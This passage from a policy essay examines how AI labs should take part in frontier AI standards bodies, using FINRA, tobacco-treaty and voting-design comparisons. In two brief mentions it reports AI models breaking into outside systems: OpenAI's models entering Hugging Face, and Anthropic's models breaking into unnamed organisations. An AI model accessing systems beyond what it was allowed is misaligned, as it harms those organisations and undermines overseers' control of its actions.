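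Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid researchers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he does not say how many seats either group would have.

The idea won support quickly. Kahn lists Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella among its endorsers, and even David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who usually opposes regulation, saw merit in it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release, a single system with power to limit access to dangerous models, and American leadership. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

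Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had favoured a government evaluator. Its 2 June blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) annotated, asked for a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would adopt several states' AI safety rules and then override state law.

### The order that stalled

The White House considered a version of Hassabis's idea. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a self-regulatory body under the SEC. The White House went as far as drafting an executive order, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

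The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it stalled because the draft lacked support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right, since officials could have listened to the two executives. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train their models, so it would lose sales if a regulator slowed the labs down.

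The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The executive order would not have given the body FINRA's powers anyway. Congress put the SEC in charge of self-regulation in the securities industry only, so compulsory membership for AI companies would probably need a new law.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

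Anthropic, OpenAI and Google went ahead with plans for a standards body without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were already in talks before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

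Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* outlined the plan, citing people familiar with it. The companies wanted to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

李 lists four main tasks for the Authority, which would support outside testing of models before release, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

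The scope was also unsettled. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The group did not expect to cover Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. The working group had not yet contacted some of the others.

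Two possible scientific advisers have closer ties to the labs. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. If she became an adviser, METR would be working under standards she had helped to write. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and also advises CAISI. Both know the subject far better than most people without such ties, but an Authority that hired them would need clear rules on when they must recuse themselves.

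No public report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026, so the comparison below relies on plans that the companies may since have changed.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Voluntary at first, then a legal condition of release | None |
| Government supervisor | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight, agency not named | None |
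| Who must take part | Almost all brokers who deal with the public | Every developer above the threshold, once testing is compulsory | Undecided |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry | Includes independent experts and open-source developers | Not announced |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, in the compulsory stage | Not announced |

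Like FINRA, the Authority would be led by industry and do technical work, but as reported, it would lack FINRA's backing from law and a government agency, so a lab that disliked a finding could ignore it or leave the Authority.

Dropping the agency could also expose the labs to antitrust claims. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions charged by New York Stock Exchange members, largely because the SEC supervised those commissions. If three rival labs agreed to delay their models without federal supervision, a competitor or a prosecutor could call the agreement collusion. The slowdown Hassabis had in mind would carry much less legal risk under federal oversight.

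### Speed and expertise

The best argument for letting the labs start is that governments are slow to agree. Codex allows up to five years to develop a standard. Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Hassabis wants to update tests about every three months, a pace few treaty bodies could match.

The industry route has not been quick either. In July, Hassabis hoped for a working body within months, but it had not opened publicly by early December. Two companies had also helped stall the government's version.

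The argument from expertise is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues, who criticise industry control, accept that the people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and co-author Tabassi advised the US standards agency on AI, so neither has an obvious reason to flatter the labs. Industry could also pay for large-scale tests that governments have not funded.

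Expertise inside a company does not ensure that managers act on it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) cites a New York Times report from September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security for months before its models broke into Hugging Face. A body with power over its members might have forced OpenAI to address those concerns, but a purely voluntary one could only have advised it to.

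In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage argues that governing frontier AI requires standards, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. The reported plan covers standards and, through its auditors, some of the evidence, but it offers few incentives. Customers or insurers might require labs to meet the standards, but nobody has announced such a requirement.

Supporters can also point out that private bodies sometimes become more accountable, as the International Accounting Standards Board did. But that board changed after governments had adopted its standards and could make demands. The labs would have much less reason to accept such oversight if their standards spread without government help.

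### Small and open-weight developers

According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stigler described the same danger in trucking and oil. The three companies would write rules for rivals who had no part in drafting them.

How the body raises money could hurt small members or make it dependent on large ones. Suppose it costs $120 million a year and has six members. If they pay equal shares of $20 million, a lab with $40 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a developer with $100 million pays a fifth. If the members instead pay in proportion to revenue, and together earn $120 billion, the small developer pays only $100,000. But the large lab pays $40 million, a third of the budget, and can do serious damage by threatening to leave.

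Pre-release review also works differently for open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a problem the testers missed, but a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. A careful evaluator might therefore reasonably demand more of an open-weight model before release. Its developer could easily see this as bias, particularly if the evaluator belonged to competitors who sell closed models.

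Leaving such developers out is also risky. Kahn reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models in July 2026. The Authority would miss dangerous models from elsewhere if it covered only its three founders. Extending its rules to everyone would mean regulating companies that had never agreed to them. Hassabis's open-source seats would ease this problem if their holders had enough votes to influence decisions.

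### Who should write the standards

Most critics accept that the labs should supply knowledge but object to giving them control. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It calls for mandatory standards that a government authority ultimately sets, and notes that developers backslid on their own safety commitments over the past year. Yoshua Bengio made a milder version of this argument to Kahn's readers, saying he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the arrangement compulsory.

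Brookings, a US think tank, recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer if civil society and governments help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Its models are the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets capital rules for banks. Countries enforce both sets of rules through their own regulators, and neither body can fine a bank. A country that flouts the money laundering rules risks being blacklisted, which makes foreign banks wary of it.

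These examples are better evidence for enforcement than for shared rule-writing, because governments and their agencies, not banks, hold the seats in both bodies. Brookings would give AI companies a larger role than the financial industry has under either arrangement, though governments would still oversee the process. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board with a public majority is enough, because public members may acquire new conflicts of interest over time and draw the board's attention away from the public. They call this "composition drift". They also compare industry funding with the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

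Their remedy is to split the work between separate organisations with separate money:

- Neutral funders would pay for the definitions of "safe" and "tested", with no money from AI companies.
- The companies would pay for shared testing tools, which every evaluator could use.
- Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. The article suggests pairing RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

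Companies would also have to commit both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Rules agreed in advance would separate public ratings from findings confidential to the lab and from classified details. The body would certify a developer's methods and continuous monitoring, because a test result for one version of a model soon goes out of date.

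The plan would make it much harder for a lab to soften a standard by threatening to stop paying. Its weak point is that the article does not name a source of neutral money, and the obvious candidates, governments and foundations, have interests too. The Center for Democracy & Technology itself receives some of its funding from technology companies. A levy that governments collect from the labs would solve this in practice, but it would break the article's rule that no money from AI companies should go toward the standards.

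### What governments asked for

On 22 September 2026, two days before the report on the Standards Authority, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. According to Stan, Altman addressed the UN Security Council the next day and asked for national and international standards.

Earlier that month, all members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the EU, had backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones and rules against demonstrated harms over rules against hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The EU therefore supported both statements within three weeks. The two do not strictly contradict each other, since an international body could work through existing regulators, but the G20 principles leave little room for a new agency with its own powers.

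At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls on what their models can do, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". The administration was considering giving them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the Standards Authority certified the auditors, it could become more important than its lack of formal power suggests, because its three founders would also influence how Meta, Nvidia and xAI kept their promises.

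American standards could also spread abroad without any international decision. Kahn compares them with US Food and Drug Administration decisions, which many countries' drug regulators rely on. A compulsory American test would apply to every foreign developer that wanted American customers, but not to a model that a government built for its own military. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an industry-funded American body, and they want seats for allied governments from the start. As reported, the Standards Authority has no seats for any government, including the American one.

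## Which role suits which decision in an AI safety body

Governments that set up their own AI safety body can give the labs a different role in each kind of decision. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with specialists on aviation, nuclear, climate and financial institutions, suggests asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution to copy. Microsoft also wants industry standards to come first, with national law and international agreements building on them. That order may work for a test method, but it works badly for deciding how much danger the public should accept, because companies would have settled the question before governments met.

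### Where AI differs from labour and food

The ILO's employers' delegates represent millions of businesses in 187 countries, while a handful of labs, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a treaty organisation that both governments and large AI companies would join, and argues that company membership would acknowledge the greater weight of the leading AI powers. Other governments may see that as a reason to reject the proposal. When a lab and its home government want the same thing, the lab's vote effectively gives that government a second vote.

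Companies often support plans that suit their home country. Hassabis asked for an American-led standards body. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which calls for a UN-centred system and praises China's proposals. An employee's contribution does not prove that the company endorses the report, and labs sometimes oppose their governments, as Anthropic did over military uses of its models. Still, the concentration of labs is a reason to give them fewer votes than employers have at the ILO and to let each lab speak for itself. A body can easily hear from ten companies, and a trade association would hide their disagreements.

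The labs also hold evidence that nobody else has. A worker can contradict an employer about conditions in a factory, and a consumer group can buy a food and test it, but outsiders need a lab's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how government safety institutes may become less willing to enforce rules strictly because they depend on the labs for access to models. The body needs the labs to take part, but it should not let them decide questions on which nobody else can catch their mistakes.

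AI changes within months, while the main international standards organisations typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. This is a reason to give engineers more power over details that go out of date quickly, such as the questions in a test, but not over the limits themselves, because each update is also a chance to loosen a rule.

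Finally, some mistakes may be impossible to undo. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with industries that became safer by learning from accidents, and warn that an AI-enabled biological weapon or a loss of control might not allow a second attempt. The risk of irreversible harm is the strongest reason to give companies less power, because a lab gains the revenue from an early release but bears only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

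### Five decisions

Labs therefore need more chances to speak than Codex observers have, but less voting power than ILO employers have. The table proposes roles for five decisions. Governments would have the final say on all of them.

| Decision | Labs | Civil society | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure a dangerous capability | Engineers help write the tests, as a minority | Helps choose which harms to test for | Hold most seats and pick the final tests |
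| What to report after an incident | Comment in writing | Proposes text | Draft the categories and analyse the reports |
| When a lab must withhold a model | Observe and submit data | Observes and speaks, with funding | Propose the level |
| Inspection of a lab | Help write procedures and train inspectors | Asks governments to request inspections | Serve on the inspection team |
| Penalties | Defend themselves and appeal | Files complaints | Testify about the facts |

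Lab engineers can help write tests that measure a model's capabilities, because the labs' interests in measurement are close to the public's. But if a high score would force a lab to withhold its model, the lab gains from a test that produces low scores. In that case, researchers without ties to a lab should hold most of the seats on the panel that writes the test and keep the final questions secret.

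Choosing what to measure is partly political. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts how Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and dropped bias, discrimination and broader social harms from its remit. A panel of engineers and safety researchers might make the same choice without hearing from the people it affects, so civil society needs a say in what the body measures. The United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments with other institutes, which is a reason for the body to employ its own testers.

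On incident reports, the labs can say which records exist and how fast they can search them. They should not decide what to report, because they all have an interest in keeping embarrassing incidents private. The table gives civil society a stronger role here because it can speak for the victims, such as the organisations that did not notice Anthropic's models breaking in.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state must answer another's questions about a suspicious activity within ten days. An AI body could require labs to answer questions within the same time. This would supplement automatic reporting but not replace it, since a government cannot ask about an incident it has never heard of.

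Labs should have the least influence over where the withholding threshold is set. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments set the goal of defining the point at which AI risks become severe, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds. Companies have set their own, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

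Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria taken from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The benchmark comes from the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, and the scores cover written commitments, not what companies do.

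Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. If each company in turn accepts 10% more risk than the last, the accepted risk more than doubles in eight steps, although no single step looks reckless. A common threshold set by governments would stop this.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is also a good model for inspections. Under Article IX, any member can demand a surprise inspection in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspected country can protect secrets unrelated to the convention. If a 40-country AI body copied this rule but put the decision to its full membership, 30 governments would have to vote against an inspection to stop it, and the lab's home government could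 not be one of them.

Companies can still do a lot to help inspections work. Trapp, a former official of the body that carries out these inspections, recalls in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) that industry experts advised the treaty negotiators, that the industry publicly backed the ban at a 1989 conference in Canberra, and that companies later opened their plants to train inspectors. AI labs have less reason to cooperate, though. Few chemical companies earned much from weapons, so the ban cost them little, whereas an AI inspector would be examining a lab's main product. A right to inspect may also go unused. No government requested a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

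There is no reason to give companies a vote on penalties, because the accused lab and its rivals have opposing interests in the outcome. The accused lab should be able to see the evidence, respond to it and appeal. An international body would normally have to rely on governments to collect fines, and the amounts vary widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of the developer's own safety policy, which is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $40 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would cost the same lab $1.2 billion. California's approach also rewards vague policies, because it is hard to breach a policy that makes no specific commitments.

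### A withholding threshold in a 40-country body

Suppose an international body has 40 member countries, three of which have frontier labs. Its experts recommend that labs withhold any model that scores above 0.4 on a test of dangerous abilities, but the labs want a limit of 0.6. If no rule passes, each lab keeps its own threshold, so the labs gain from a deadlock. Every member votes, and the body needs two-thirds of the votes to adopt a rule, except in the last row of the table.

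| Design | Total votes | Governments a united industry needs to block the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Governments vote, labs observe | 40 | 14 |
| ILO formula, with labs in the employers' place | 160 | 7 |
| Company staff inside delegations | 40 | 14, some of which it may already have |
| Experts propose, two-thirds of governments must approve | 40 | 14 |
| Experts propose, two-thirds of governments must reject | 40 | 27 |

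If labs only observe, the rule needs 27 votes, so 14 governments can block it.

Under the ILO formula, each country has two government votes, one industry vote and one civil society vote, which replaces the workers' vote. The rule needs a two-thirds majority, or 107 of the 160 votes, so 54 votes can block it. Industry has 40 and needs 14 more, which seven governments could supply if both delegates of each voted with it. Civil society's 40 votes would offset only half of industry's, because a two-thirds majority takes two votes in favour for each vote against. Under a simple majority, the two groups' votes would cancel out, and industry would need 20 governments to block the rule whether or not the two groups had votes.

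This assumes that someone fills all 40 industry seats, although 37 of the countries have no frontier lab. If the labs' local branches and business partners fill them, a few companies could control as many votes as 20 governments. If the seats stay empty and the body follows the ILO's rule that neither side can vote without the other, 37 civil society delegates lose their votes. Industry then has three votes out of 86 and needs 13 governments on its side. The formula therefore either gives the labs far too much power or takes the vote away from most of their critics.

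With company staff inside delegations, industry still formally needs 14 governments to object. But if six governments have no AI specialists of their own and follow the advice of the company employee on their delegation, industry has to persuade only eight others. The public record would show 14 governments objecting, with no sign that a company had decided six of the votes.

When experts propose the rule and two-thirds of governments must approve it, industry again needs 14 governments to block it but has less chance to weaken the text. In the observer design, 21 governments could amend the limit from 0.4 to 0.6, and supporters of a strict rule might accept this to avoid having none. In the expert design, governments could only approve the proposal or send it back with published reasons, so the labs' allies would have to defend having no rule.

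Industry has the hardest time blocking a limit when the experts' proposal takes effect unless two-thirds of governments reject it. Similarly, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. Governments may be reluctant to let experts bind them on something as valuable as AI, and countries with frontier labs may refuse to join. A compromise would let the experts' limit apply for one year and then require a simple majority of governments to keep it. In a body of 40 governments, industry would need 27 to stop the limit at the start and 20 to end it after a year.

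If the body decides only by consensus, none of this arithmetic applies. A single government could block the rule under any of these designs, so labs would need to persuade only the most sympathetic one.

### The case for shutting companies out

Governments have already tried to exclude an industry from decisions about its own product. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which has 183 parties, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. According to *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022), no other convention negotiated at the WHO explicitly tries to manage the risks a particular industry poses.

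WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the parties to its tobacco treaty adopted in 2008, assume a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health. Under the guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and in public where possible. Governments should not put company employees on policy committees or on delegations to the treaty's meetings, and should not accept a voluntary code in place of a law. Companies must still report on their production, marketing and lobbying, and face penalties for false information. A government can therefore require information from an industry without giving it a role in making policy.

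Most governments have followed the guidelines only in part. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017) checked 24 of the recommendations in 155 countries and found that governments had carried out 16% of them. The study may miss informal practices. It also found that new rules usually covered only health ministries, so companies could turn to finance or trade ministries instead, or work through lobbyists and front groups, which few rules mentioned.

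The treaty's November 2025 conference in Geneva showed how companies can work around exclusion. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International had met with Honduras's government to coordinate the country's position. Brazilian industry representatives could not enter the conference, but they met Brazil's ambassador in Geneva. Vera Files' *Tobacco industry friendly officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference* describes a Philippine delegation full of officials sympathetic to the industry, whom a ban on company employees would not exclude.

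Delegates in Geneva could not agree on how to treat e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products, and postponed the subject to 2027. *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that one campaigner called the make-up of the delegations "a bit out of control". The need for consensus probably also contributed to the delay, because a few governments could block a decision.

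Evidence from India, where many states have their own policies under Article 5.3, is more encouraging. For *Implementing the World Health Organization*, Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) held group discussions with 258 officials and civil society representatives from 17 states. Participants thought the policies had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies turn down the industry's money. But only six of the states had an oversight committee that had ever met, and the study recorded perceptions rather than measuring effects.

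Protection can also weaken quickly. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* found that interference had worsened in 46 countries and eased in 34. New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd in two years, according to Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index*, though a minister said the industry had no part in the government's health policies. The scores are compiled by campaigners who want stricter rules, so they are weaker evidence than an independent audit. A statistical comparison of 30 countries, *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, found that countries with more interference had weaker tobacco controls and more smokers, but it cannot show which caused which.

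The case for excluding companies is weaker for AI than for tobacco because the conflict of interest is less complete. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, while many AI models do useful work and the labs would suffer from a catastrophe. Health officials can also restrict advertising without a tobacco company's help, whereas testing an unreleased model requires the lab's cooperation. Three parts of the tobacco approach would still suit an AI body: keeping company employees off delegations that decide on thresholds and penalties, requiring labs to hand over data, and refusing to accept the labs' own standards as a substitute for law.

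### The case for a full vote

Bayer argues that large technology companies already have great influence through lobbying, and that formal membership would channel it into an open and accountable process. She adds that companies can often agree on standards when rival states cannot, citing the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an association that sets standards for Wi-Fi. But she would give governments a veto over the basic ethical standards. Supporters of formal membership could also argue that labs are more likely to follow rules they have voted for.

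The ILO's experience is only partly encouraging, since employers and workers bargained over the platform work convention in private before the public vote. Agreement on Wi-Fi is also weak evidence that labs would agree on a threshold for withholding models, because manufacturers all gain when their devices can connect to each other, while a lab loses money when it has to withhold a model.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more limited role for the leading labs. They would join the core group at the international AI summits, as observers if only countries can be members, while the countries decide the agenda. The paper doesn't ask for the labs to have a vote, even though two of its co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. Governments would get the labs' knowledge either way, and a vote would mainly give the labs the power to block decisions.

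Giving labs a vote is easier to justify within limits that governments have already set. If governments fix the threshold, as in the earlier example, a technical group that includes lab engineers could vote on which safeguards allow a model above it to be released.

### Safeguards and their costs

The body could publish every draft and, as the IPCC does, publish the comments with the drafters' replies. If a draft attracted 400 comments and each reply took two hours, replying would occupy five people for a month. Some comments would also contain details that could help an attacker, so officials would have to remove those details and say that they had done so.

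A cap on company staff in national delegations would limit how many governments a lab could advise from the inside. The body could allow each delegation one company adviser, who would advise only on technical questions and could not speak or vote for the country. Governments without their own specialists would lose the most from this cap. To help them, the body could hire ten independent experts for any delegation to consult, which would cost about $1.5 million a year at $150,000 each. Companies would probably respond by lobbying ministries at home, so governments would also need to publish their meetings with labs.

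Requiring labs to hand over test results and incident records would make the body less dependent on what labs choose to reveal. Governments would have to write this duty into national law and punish false answers. Holding the records would make the body a target for spies, so inspectors should read the most sensitive ones on the lab's premises without taking copies. The body must also employ enough people to read the records it receives. Fooks and colleagues found that governments systematically neglected the tobacco recommendations that would have helped them monitor the industry.

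Rules also need review dates, because a test that works today may miss next year's dangers. The body could review its tests every three months and the withholding threshold once a year. Each review would give companies another chance to loosen the rules, and a consumer group would have to follow five reviews a year on a much smaller budget than theirs. If a review ends without agreement, the existing limit should stay in force so nobody gains by stalling. The body should also publish a reason for every change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety policies without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a weakening of safeguards.
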